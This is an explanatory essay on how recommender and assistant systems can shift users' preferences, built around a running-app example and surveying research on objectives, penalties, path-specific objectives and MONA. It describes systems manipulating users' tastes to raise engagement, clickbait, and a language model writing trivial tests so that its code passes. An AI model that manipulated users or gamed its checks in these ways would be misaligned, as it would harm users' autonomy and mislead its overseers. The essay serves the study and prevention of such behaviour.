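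Held-out users can still be affected by everyone else. Luo and colleagues warn that recommenders pool data, so what one group watches can alter what another group sees. They changed the feeds of only 10% of users, which limited the problem. After a launch, however, a small held-out group would get its suggestions from a model trained almost entirely on data from people who see their pace. The company can avoid this by giving the held-out group a model trained only on its own data, though the suggestions would be somewhat worse. Runners also talk to each other, which separate training data can't prevent.

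The company should also keep a copy of the model it launched with and test it on new data every month. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 20% to 30% among ordinary users and from 20% to 26% among held-out users. Seasons, slips and ordinary drift could explain the 6-point rise that both groups share. The company can use the monthly random suggestions, repeated questions and records of who left to help explain the other 4 points.

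Rising accuracy doesn't prove that a system understands people better, because they may have moved towards its predictions, as the runner did with the crude model. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's problem. In each round, an AI predicted whether the player would take one box or two, and then the player chose. For some players, the AI predicted two boxes every time, and its accuracy rose over the rounds as more of them took two boxes. These players presumably wanted the money as much in the last round as in the first, so rising accuracy doesn't show that preferences have changed either.

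Companies may also read too much into a test that finds no effect. With 1,560 people in each group, an observed difference of zero is still compatible with a true difference of about 3.5 points in either direction. An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If half the runners care more about speed after seeing their pace, and the other half find the figure so irritating that they care less, the group's average will be the same as that of runners who never saw it. To detect this, the company would have to compare each runner's answers with those she gave at the start, and check whether they changed more, in either direction, among people who saw their pace than among people who didn't.

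## Deciding which preferences the system should serve

Suppose the experiment shows that the pace figure has changed the runner's preferences. Over ten weeks, the weight she puts on pace has risen from 0.3 to 0.76. The company has to decide which route to suggest tomorrow morning. By her old weight, the scenic route is worth 0.7 and the fast one 0.3. By her new weight, the fast route is worth 0.76 and the scenic one 0.24.

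People sometimes tell a system in advance to ignore requests they may make later. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that and order her some fast food, so the assistant must disobey one of her two instructions.

The running company has to decide whether to change the runner at all by putting her pace on the screen. It also has to decide what to do for her once she has changed, and an approach that suits the first decision may be a bad one for the second.

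### Why more data can't settle it

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could come to have, and exactly how the system's actions would lead to each. That knowledge still isn't enough to decide which preferences to serve, because Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana, on her sofa, are identical when described this way. If an assistant might be dealing with either of them, and the designer thinks it should leave Bob alone and get Diana moving, any rule based only on the scores these reward functions give will be wrong about one of them, because it has to treat them alike.

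A designer could separate the two cases by adding to the description that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. But she would be relying on her own decision that truth and health matter, which she didn't learn from Bob's or Diana's scores. She can reasonably make that decision by hand for a product with one narrow purpose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so for a social media feed, which may influence a user's hobbies, holidays and politics.

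### Four objectives that allow for change

Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives meant to avoid the faults of real-time, initial and final reward. In the formulas below, E is the average over random outcomes, π is the system's policy, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

**Natural-shifts reward** scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system:

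maximise E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

The aim is to avoid lock-in. Suppose that, without the app, the runner's friends would have raised her weight on pace from 0.3 to 0.4 by June. In June the app would use that weight, which reflects her friends' influence but not the app's. It would score the fast route at 0.4 and the scenic one at 0.6, and suggest the scenic one.

This fails for Derek, the would-be poet. He would keep his dream if left alone, so the assistant judges everything by that dream and pushes him into a life he will hate. The objective also ignores any improvement the system itself causes. If a pupil would never have liked mathematics without her tutoring software, the software must keep scoring her lessons as if they still bored her.

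**Constrained real-time reward** uses the person's preferences at each moment, but rules out any policy that alters how those preferences develop:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ], subject to P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

This objective prevents influence by definition, but it also prevents nearly everything else the system could do. If each fast run makes the runner care more about pace than they otherwise would, the app can't suggest even one. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

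**Privileged reward** picks one version of the person, θ*, and scores every step by that version's preferences:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

This suits a designer who is convinced that one version of a person is the right judge, such as the calm and well-informed one. Carroll and colleagues put two famous ideals in this group. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed an omniscient ideal observer. Neither judge exists to give ratings, so the designer has to choose a real one, and she may choose badly. If she chooses Derek the dreamer, the assistant again makes him a poet.

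**ParetoUD** is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person whom the system could bring about must consider its policy at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chose, the resulting version of Taylor would be glad of it, and every version agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

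The runner's versions disagree more. If the app raises the share of fast runs from f to f′, the average value of a run changes by (f′ − f)(2w − 1), so raising the share is a loss to the version with w = 0.3 and lowering it is a loss to the version with w = 0.76. The app therefore can't change the mix at all, though it could recommend a path that is both faster and prettier than the one she would have taken. ParetoUD also becomes stricter as a system becomes more influential, because each new version of the user that the system could create gets a veto.

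The objectives give these results in the three main examples:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her on the sofa |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the sofa |
| Privileged reward, earlier self | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her on the sofa |
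| Privileged reward, later self | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the sofa |

The only objective that gets Diana off the sofa also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To help Diana and protect Bob, a designer needs some reason to trust Diana's later self but not Bob's, and philosophers have suggested several.

### Desires that people have left behind

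Derek's story is partly autobiographical. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) recalls that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does.

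Many desires don't raise the problem because they only matter while the person still has them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if she still feels like it then. The runner's wish for scenery may have been like that. If she wanted to run by the canal because she enjoyed it, the wish matters little once she stops enjoying it.

Other desires rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks a person can rationally ignore such a desire after changing her mind, unless she regards the change as a corruption. He argues the same about future desires, using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man is convinced that those later values are worthless, Parfit says, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight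 as his present values.

Parfit's advice for the runner depends on when the company asks her. Before she has seen the pace figure, she can give no weight to a future self who cares about it, if she thinks caring about it would be foolish. Once she has changed her mind, she can dismiss her old view just as reasonably. His position therefore favours whoever is making the decision, which helps the runner more than it helps a company that can choose when to ask her. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also has doubts about Parfit's starting point, his case for ignoring desires that people no longer care about.

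### How the preference came about

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* to argue against the utilitarian idea that a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. They adjust to his situation without his knowing it, unlike the desires of a Buddhist who trains himself to want less.

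If the app suggested only flat roads and the runner came to think hills weren't worth the trouble, that would be close to sour grapes. Her love of pace is a less clear case, because she could have taken the scenic route any morning. But it may have grown without her noticing, and if so, Elster's argument gives the company a reason not to treat her satisfaction with her pace as proof that she is better off.

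Harry Frankfurt's work suggests asking what the runner thinks of her desire now. In 1971 he distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. His unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if he has no view about which of his desires should win. His account supports helping the runner stop checking her pace if she does it compulsively and wishes she could stop, and suggesting the fast route if she is glad to have become competitive.

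The app may have changed that wish too. People who spend months among runners who compare times may come to want to be someone who cares about times. Frankfurt recognised a related problem. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, he says that a person can feel a lack of freedom when his will matches his higher-order wishes only by "a happy chance" and not through his own doing. A designer could therefore ask the runner whether she endorses her interest in pace and whether she had any part in choosing it.

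DR-MDPs have trouble representing her answer. They score what happens to a person but don't directly score the change from one version of her to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores. Giang, a character in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), shows why they would be useful. He values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, and spending time with his friend Gail could help him do that. An assistant that based its choices only on his opinion of jokes would keep him away from her.

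### Weighing one self against another

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. Her usual example is becoming a parent. Paul argues that people can't choose such experiences in the ordinary way, by predicting how good each outcome would be, because they can't know beforehand what the new life will be like for them. She suggests that they can instead choose whether to find out. Learning to care about pace is a much smaller change, and the runner can try it for a fortnight, but Paul's approach suggests that the company could ask her, before it displays the figure, whether she wants to discover what it is like to run for time.

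Asking a person afterwards whether she approves is less informative if the system has changed her values. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, such as listing healthy food first on a menu, is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it once they had thought clearly about the evidence. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes people's values, as *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains. A government could push someone into parenthood against his wishes, and he might then love the child so much that he approved of the push.

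The later self's opinion may depend on which choice is made. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had.

The natural repair is to require approval both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as a generalisation of that idea. But Pettigrew thinks the simple version fails, and gives two cases in which someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers say how much he values each life:

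| Case | Child-free life, judged now | Life as a parent, judged now | Child-free life, judged after adopting | Life as a parent, judged after adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting, both before and after, so a push towards it passes the before-and-after test and would also pass ParetoUD. But he would be giving up a life he values at 120 for one he will come to value at 12. Pettigrew thinks he would be better off staying child-free and living with a slight regret.

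Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves and take a weighted average of their values. If the present self gets three times the weight of the future one, the unhappy parent's value for adopting is (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, which is less than 120. For the happy parent it is (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, which is more than 12. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if these averages favoured it both before and after the nudge. He would therefore allow the government to nudge the happy parent, even though that parent currently prefers to remain child-free.

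That result should worry anyone designing a persuasive system. The future self's 128 is so high that giving him just over a thirtieth of the weight would justify the nudge. A system that could make people wildly enthusiastic about almost anything could often pass the test. Pettigrew allows someone to give no weight to a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, but that exception wouldn't cover an enthusiasm for short videos.

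Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral on whether scores from different selves share a scale. ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale because it never compares one self's 12 with another's 120, but it can't detect that the unhappy parent's life has got worse. Pettigrew's method can, but only if the 12 and the 120 measure the same thing. A designer also has to know how much weight to give each self. Pettigrew suggests learning the weights from what people say and from their past choices, though he accepts that some people won't have settled on any.

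If the runner's scores do share a scale, his method gives different answers to the company's two questions. Before the change, if her present self gets three-quarters of the weight, a future of fast runs is worth (3/4 × 0.3) + (1/4 × 0.76) = 0.415 to her, against 0.7 for carrying on as she is, so the company shouldn't set out to change her. Her future self would need more than about 87% of the weight to reverse that conclusion. After the change, if her new self gets three-quarters of the weight, tomorrow's fast run is worth 0.645 and the scenic one 0.355. The app should then suggest the fast route, even though it shouldn't have changed her preference.

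### Serving the person who is there now

There is a good case for doing what the runner currently wants. Tomorrow's run is for her as she is now, even if she would have enjoyed the canal more ten weeks ago. Adults often change their minds, and they don't owe a software company an explanation. The company can't reliably tell from its records whether she has lost sight of something important or has just discovered that she likes racing. If it could overrule her based on what it thought she truly wanted, it could justify almost anything, and it would have a commercial interest in concluding that she truly wanted to use the app more.

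Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of paternalism. A means paternalist helps people achieve the ends they already have, for instance by making it easier to save for a retirement they want. An ends paternalist replaces their ends with better ones. Sending the runner to the canal for her own good would be ends paternalism. Parfit thinks that what is best for someone depends equally on every part of her life, but he grants that forcing her to do what is best for her can be wrong because it infringes her autonomy.

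The objection to serving people's current preferences is that a company can change those preferences first, then get approval from the people whose preferences it changed. Elster argues that if people's preferences adapted to anything, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, and the instruction to satisfy preferences would no longer rule anything out. *Constructive Alignment* likewise argues that satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

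This is a strong objection to using the runner's present satisfaction to justify having changed her, but a much weaker reason to overrule her tomorrow morning. The company could reasonably judge a planned influence by standards it wrote down beforehand, including her own earlier ones, and then respect what she asks for if the change happens anyway. It should make exceptions if she disowns the new desire or if the change depended on deceiving her. Alice's case is harder. She meant her first instruction for the moment when she would want to cancel it, so obeying it isn't ordinary paternalism. But she may have learned something since, and an assistant that can never release her from a promise has locked her in. When Alice gives the instruction, the designer could ask how she wants to be able to withdraw it.

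### Targets other than preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the view that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's combined. They argue that preferences aren't basic, either as a description of what moves people or as a standard for what a system ought to do. They propose that a system should instead follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects.

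A running app might act as a coach. A good coach asks what a runner hopes to get out of running, warns her about injuries, and doesn't try to make her dependent on coaching. The company could follow those norms without first deciding whether the runner's January or June preferences were her real ones. But coaches also tend to care about times, so following their norms could push her towards pace, just as the display did. It would help to negotiate the norms with people who run for pleasure as well as with racers.

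*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also focuses on what people value but proposes a richer record of it. It argues that utility functions, rankings of options and unstructured text are all poor at separating values from other signals. It proposes "thick" models of value, which would give values and norms enough structure for a system to tell enduring values from fleeting preferences, account for the social setting of a choice, and apply values in new domains. A thick model of the runner's values might record that she runs to pay attention to the place where she lives. The app could then suggest a new footpath through the woods, a suggestion it couldn't derive from a weight of 0.7 on scenery.

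How long someone has held a value is an unreliable test of whether a system should serve it. A runner who has judged herself by her pace for ten years may have learned to do so from the app. Her description of why she runs can also change, so a designer who replaces preferences with values still has to decide which year's description to use. *Constructive Alignment* treats preferences as layered, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and acknowledges that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Recording several layers would at least let the company notice when they conflict. If the runner asks for the fast route every morning but writes that she runs to see the canal, the app can point out the conflict and let her decide.

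## Limiting a system's influence during training

Suppose the running company decides that its app shouldn't gain anything by making the runner care more about pace. Its engineers could penalise the app for changing her preferences, or leave the change out of the app's score. To do either, they would need to predict how different suggestions would affect what she likes.

### Modelling how preferences move

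Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned findings from psychology into rules for predicting this. A person's preferences p are a list of numbers, one for each feature of the items on offer, and each item v is a list of the same length. One rule describes mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them often:

p_t+1 = p_t + γ(v_t − p_t), with γ between 0 and 1

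This rule gives the hypothetical 10% weekly increase in the runner example when γ = 0.1 and she takes a fast route (v = 1) every time. If she ran only scenic routes (v = 0), w would fall by 10% each week.

A second rule describes operant conditioning, in which people do more of what turned out better than they expected and less of what turned out worse:

p_t+1 = p_t + γ|s_t|(sign(s_t)v_t − p_t)

Here s_t is the surprise, which is positive if she liked the item more than her recent average. Twenty dull runs on flat roads would make her fonder of flat roads under mere exposure, but could put her off them under operant conditioning, so an engineer who chose the wrong rule might penalise the wrong suggestions.

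The size of γ is also uncertain. In an advertising experiment cited by Curmei and colleagues, each further exposure to a product with certain proportions raised people's rating of them by 0.2 points out of seven, but by only 0.03 if the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. When Curmei's team simulated their rules, mere exposure produced fairly steady ratings, while operant conditioning made ratings swing, a pattern they hadn't found in the psychological literature. They didn't test either rule on data from a working recommender.

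They also simulated a recommender that suggested only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. Under mere exposure, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity, because it kept pushing the user towards new parts of the catalogue. A company that rewards diversity as a safeguard may therefore end up rewarding influence over users' tastes. *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* (Curmei, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops these models, similarly argues that a recommender can raise engagement by making people more predictable.

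*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender that assumes fixed preferences while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the recommender still learns what they like, but it can polarise them if it sticks closely to what has worked so far. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their existing tastes. If real users do this, an engineer who treats every ignored suggestion as a sign of dislike will misread them.

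Instead of writing down a rule, engineers can learn one from records. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained on what a recommender had offered people and what they had chosen. The network estimates each person's next preferences from her history, and a formula converts those into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. To forecast a new recommender's effect, engineers let it make an offer, simulate the person's choice, add both to her history and repeat.

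This method estimates how preferences change, but engineers still have to supply the formula that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates stayed fairly accurate when that formula was somewhat wrong. They also found that worse formulas usually predicted choices less accurately, which would help engineers detect the problem. Engineers wouldn't always detect it, because different preferences can fit the same choices equally well, as in the case of the runner's seventeen fast mornings.

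### Penalising the change

Once they have a forecast, engineers can compare the preferences a recommender would produce with preferences they consider safe. Carroll and colleagues used two safe versions of each user: the user as she was at the start, and the user as she would have become with a recommender that made random suggestions. They called the second version's development "natural". If an item is worth much more to the actual user than to the safe versions, the recommender has probably changed her. They therefore trained it to maximise

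E[ Σ_t ( r(u_t) + a × r(u_0) + b × r(u_t, natural) ) ]

where r is the value of the chosen item by the preferences in brackets, and a and b set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the app has raised the runner's w to 0.76, random suggestions would have left it at 0.4, and a and b are both 1. The fast route scores 0.76 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.46, and the scenic route scores 0.24 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.54. The app therefore suggests the scenic route, although she now prefers the fast one. The penalty reduces the app's incentive to change her preferences, but it also makes the app act against them once they have changed.

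Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made choices less random near 80 degrees and especially near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. The results for recommenders with and without long-term planning were:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
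|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by giving people things that their earlier selves would, on balance, have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented that, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this drop of about 30% slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is less impressive than it looks, because they were trained to maximise it.

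These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the users change. When the researchers used their learned model instead, both to train the recommenders and to judge them, the penalised one still scored higher. The model's estimate for that recommender was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52), but it greatly overestimated the unpenalised one, which a company would most need to catch. It put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and its score by natural preferences at 1.48 instead of −1.83.

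The researchers also designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from influencing users. The simulated users shifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, an idea from economics. Curmei and colleagues object that the paper doesn't discuss whether people using recommenders behave this way. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, so an app trained this way might never introduce the runner to hills she would come to love.

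### Leaving the change out of the score

A penalty lowers a system's score when it changes someone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose making such changes irrelevant to the score, so that the system has no reason to cause or prevent them. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately altering it could easily do harm. Their main example is a user's preferences.

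The app's suggestions can affect its score directly, because the runner likes some routes better than others, or by changing what she likes. The engineers keep the direct effect and cut the other one, in four steps:

1. They mark w as delicate.
2. They predict how w would develop under some default. This could be a policy they trust, a simple rule for how preferences usually drift, or no change at all.
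3. They score each possible plan as if w followed that default path, whatever the app suggests.
4. They train the app to maximise this score.

In the earlier calculation, the fast route beat the scenic one by 14.8 points to 14.7 over 21 weeks, because it made her like fast routes. With w held at 0.3 in the calculation, the fast route gets 21 × 0.3 = 6.3 points and the scenic one still gets 14.7. If her running club raises w to 0.76 anyway, the engineers can hold it at that value from then on. The app, unlike the penalised one, will then match her current preferences and suggest the fast route.

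Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary robot pushes the person into the river to get past. A robot with a path-specific objective goes the long way round and eats less ice cream. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path.

A path-specific objective doesn't stop a system from changing people in ways it gains nothing from. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, the researchers assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The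 researchers call preferences stable if side effects on them are unlikely to do harm. The method is safe only if preferences are stable, and the researchers know of no general way to prove that they are.

Engineers also need to observe the delicate state at least partly and draw a correct causal diagram. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effect engineers want to remove, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty to the site, because they assumed that a site may build loyalty by giving good service. If a company described compulsive use as loyalty, its system would be free to encourage compulsive use.

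### Shortening the horizon

Engineers can avoid forecasting preferences by making the system plan less far ahead. In the runner's example, an app that plans 20 weeks ahead or less has no incentive to change her. In their 2024 paper on DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues add that a system can't learn influence that takes more steps than it plans for.

The shortest planning horizon isn't always the safest, as clickbait shows. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site gives 5 points to a good article and 7 to one with an irresistible but misleading headline. After one misleading headline she loses trust, and from then on she gives good articles 1 point and clickbait 3. (These numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Carroll and colleagues.) A system that considers only the next article picks clickbait every time and earns 7 + 9 × 3 = 34 points over ten articles, while ten good articles would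 have earned 50. A system that planned all ten would show nine good articles and then one clickbait article, for a total of 52.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives slow changes in taste more time to increase the system's reward, so lengthening it removes one incentive to influence users and may create another. In the simulation with preferences on a circle, the short-sighted recommender still moved users in the same direction as the far-sighted one, only less. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. The video site, for example, picks one video at a time, but it bases each choice on predicted viewing time for the whole session.

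Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of foresight without letting the system plan. They train it to maximise only the reward for its next step, but add an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must base this judgement on a suggestion's expected effects, not on what happens afterwards. If the running company used a coach as overseer, she would judge each week's suggestion by what she expected it to do for the runner. Training would then not reward the app for spending this month preparing the runner to give higher ratings in the autumn.

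In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but solved the actual problems better. In another experiment, the old behaviour could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the system's incentive to control later states and rewards, but not its incentive to win the overseer's approval. The app might therefore suggest whatever impresses the coach. The method also can't prevent sycophancy, since a single flattering reply needs no planning, and the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. None of the experiments involved people whose preferences could change, so using the method to limit a system's influence on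 preferences is still a proposal.

### Setting a limit on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. They treat alignment as a problem of control, in which the designer limits how a person's preferences may develop while the system tries to improve her well-being. A system may use only policies that meet five criteria:

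- Inner coherence: the system may not create more than a set amount of conflict between her passing wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set level.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may move only so far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
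- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because once converted, he is happy with his conspiracy theories. Epistemic integrity would protect him, because the theories are false, and it would still let an AI trainer get Diana to exercise.

Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. If π is the system's policy, π₀ the baseline policy and d a measure of distance, the condition is

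Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose the runner's w would have stayed at 0.3 without the app, and the company sets δ at 0.2. On the original path, her distance from the baseline is 0.19 after three weeks and 0.24 after four, so her distance first exceeds δ in the fourth week. Over ten weeks the distances add up to about 2.9, which the company would compare with B.

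Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance at each moment. The app could move her by the full 0.2 in the first week and then hold her there. To limit speed, the company would also have to cap how much Δ can grow in a week. The formula also compares averages, so if the app is equally likely to leave her w at 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3 and the measured influence is zero.

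These faults are easy to repair, and the paper calls its mathematics a sketch. It reports no experiments and leaves the distance measure, the baseline and the limits to the designer. But it separates what the system does from how the interface presents it, which the other methods tend not to do. The pace figure on the runner's screen can therefore count as influence even though no algorithm selected it.

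### What would have happened otherwise

To apply the penalty or the bounded-influence condition, the company has to specify how the runner would have developed without the app. A path-specific objective also needs a default path. The choice of baseline can decide whether the app passes. After ten weeks her w is 0.76, so measured against her starting point of 0.3, the app has moved her by 0.46. If her friends would have raised her w to 0.4 by then, the app has moved her by 0.36.

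Suppose the company uses random suggestions as its baseline, and 80% of the routes in its catalogue are fast. By the mere exposure rule, random suggestions would have raised her w from 0.3 to about 0.63 on average, so the app's influence appears to be only 0.13. With a limit of 0.2, the app passes under this baseline, though it fails under the first two. A company could lower its measured influence just by adding more fast routes to the catalogue. If the random suggestions are shown with the usual pace figure, the baseline also includes that figure's effect, so it isn't counted as the app's influence.

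Doing nothing is hard to define for an app that has to list its routes in some order. Researchers can use a held-out group to measure what happens under one alternative, but they still have to decide which alternative is the right comparison. Carroll and colleagues accept that an inaction baseline is hard to define in practice and regard that as a reason for more caution. *Constructive Alignment* allows other baselines, such as a human tutor for educational software, and points out that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

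### A change that the penalty misses

The company also has to measure preferences, and it will probably use the categories it already has. The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues represents a user's preferences as one number for each feature of the items. If scenery isn't a feature, the model can't record that the user cares about it.

So far the runner's weights on pace and scenery have added up to 1, so when one rose, the other fell. Suppose instead that they can move separately, and start at 0.3 for pace and 0.7 for scenery. To measure her interest in pace alone, the company offers her two equally scenic routes every month, one faster than the other. She picks the faster route 77% of the time. The company then penalises the app for any change in that percentage.

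Over the next year the app suggests mostly dull roads, and her weight on scenery falls to 0.3. Her weight on pace stays the same, so she still picks the faster of two equally scenic routes 77% of the time, and the penalty is zero. But when she has to choose between the fast, dull route and the slow, scenic one, she now takes the fast route on half of mornings, up from 17% a year earlier. Bounded influence could fail in the same way, because *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing people's choices in a fixed situation when nobody can observe their preferences directly. If that situation is a choice between two equally scenic routes, her choices haven't changed.

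The penalty may even make the unrecorded change more likely. Suppose the app could get her to accept ten more suggestions a year by making her keener on pace, or eight more by letting her interest in scenery fade, but can't do both. Without a penalty, it does best by making her keener on pace, but a penalty worth five suggestions would cut that gain to five, so it would do better by letting her interest in scenery fade. A path-specific objective that marks only pace as delicate also leaves the app with an incentive to let her interest in scenery fade.

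The company could start recording scenery and penalise changes in that too. She might still lose interest in running with her sister, which the app has never recorded. Keeping some measures out of training would help, such as which of an outside organiser's two events she chooses or how she describes a good run. If those change while the penalised measure stays the same, the engineers have reason to suspect that the app is influencing her in a way their penalty doesn't cover.

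## Choosing what to measure and what to show users

Before training its algorithm, the running company decided to record pace but not scenery, to show pace as a number on the screen, and to put "speed runner" on the runner's profile. The company can reverse each of these decisions without changing the algorithm.

### What to record

An app can describe a route by one feature or by thousands. With pace alone, the model wrongly implied that the runner disliked running fast. With thousands of features, it might predict her well, but neither she nor an auditor could read what it had learned. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a few named dimensions instead. They asked a language model why someone might pick each of two options, had it condense the reasons into dimensions, and learned each person's weights on those dimensions alone. For films, the ten dimensions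 included emotional depth, action and humour.

The ten named dimensions predicted people's choices of film 6.8 percentage points more accurately than ten random dimensions did, and their choices in moral dilemmas 8.1 points more accurately. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named ones also did about as well as, or better than, ten unnamed dimensions that a standard statistical method had picked to capture as much variation as possible. A readable description can therefore be as accurate as an unreadable one of the same size.

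It can still leave out a lot. The ten film dimensions covered only about 15% of the differences between films in the underlying model's representation, and fifteen dimensions for chatbot answers covered 6%. Someone who picks films for the costumes may find that no dimension fits. A longer list helps only if people's choices can separate the dimensions. The runner's flat runs were all beside the canal, so those choices couldn't separate a preference for flat routes from a preference for the canal.

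Who writes a list partly determines what it leaves out. Engineers tend to choose what a sensor already records. A language model suggests common reasons, and Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that it may pass on its biases. Users know more about their own lives, but different users want different things. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people some AI-generated interfaces and got 332 requests for changes. One person wanted a second chart inside a budget pie chart, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third didn't care about the proportions.

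A reasonable compromise is a short common list that each user can add to. The app may not be able to score new routes for "fog on the canal", but it can ask the runner about them instead of assuming that fog doesn't matter to her.

She should also be able to retire a dimension. If she retires pace, the app has to stop using it to choose her routes, because hiding the figure alone wouldn't change which routes it picks. The company should record the date, so that an analyst doesn't later mistake the change for a loss of interest in speed.

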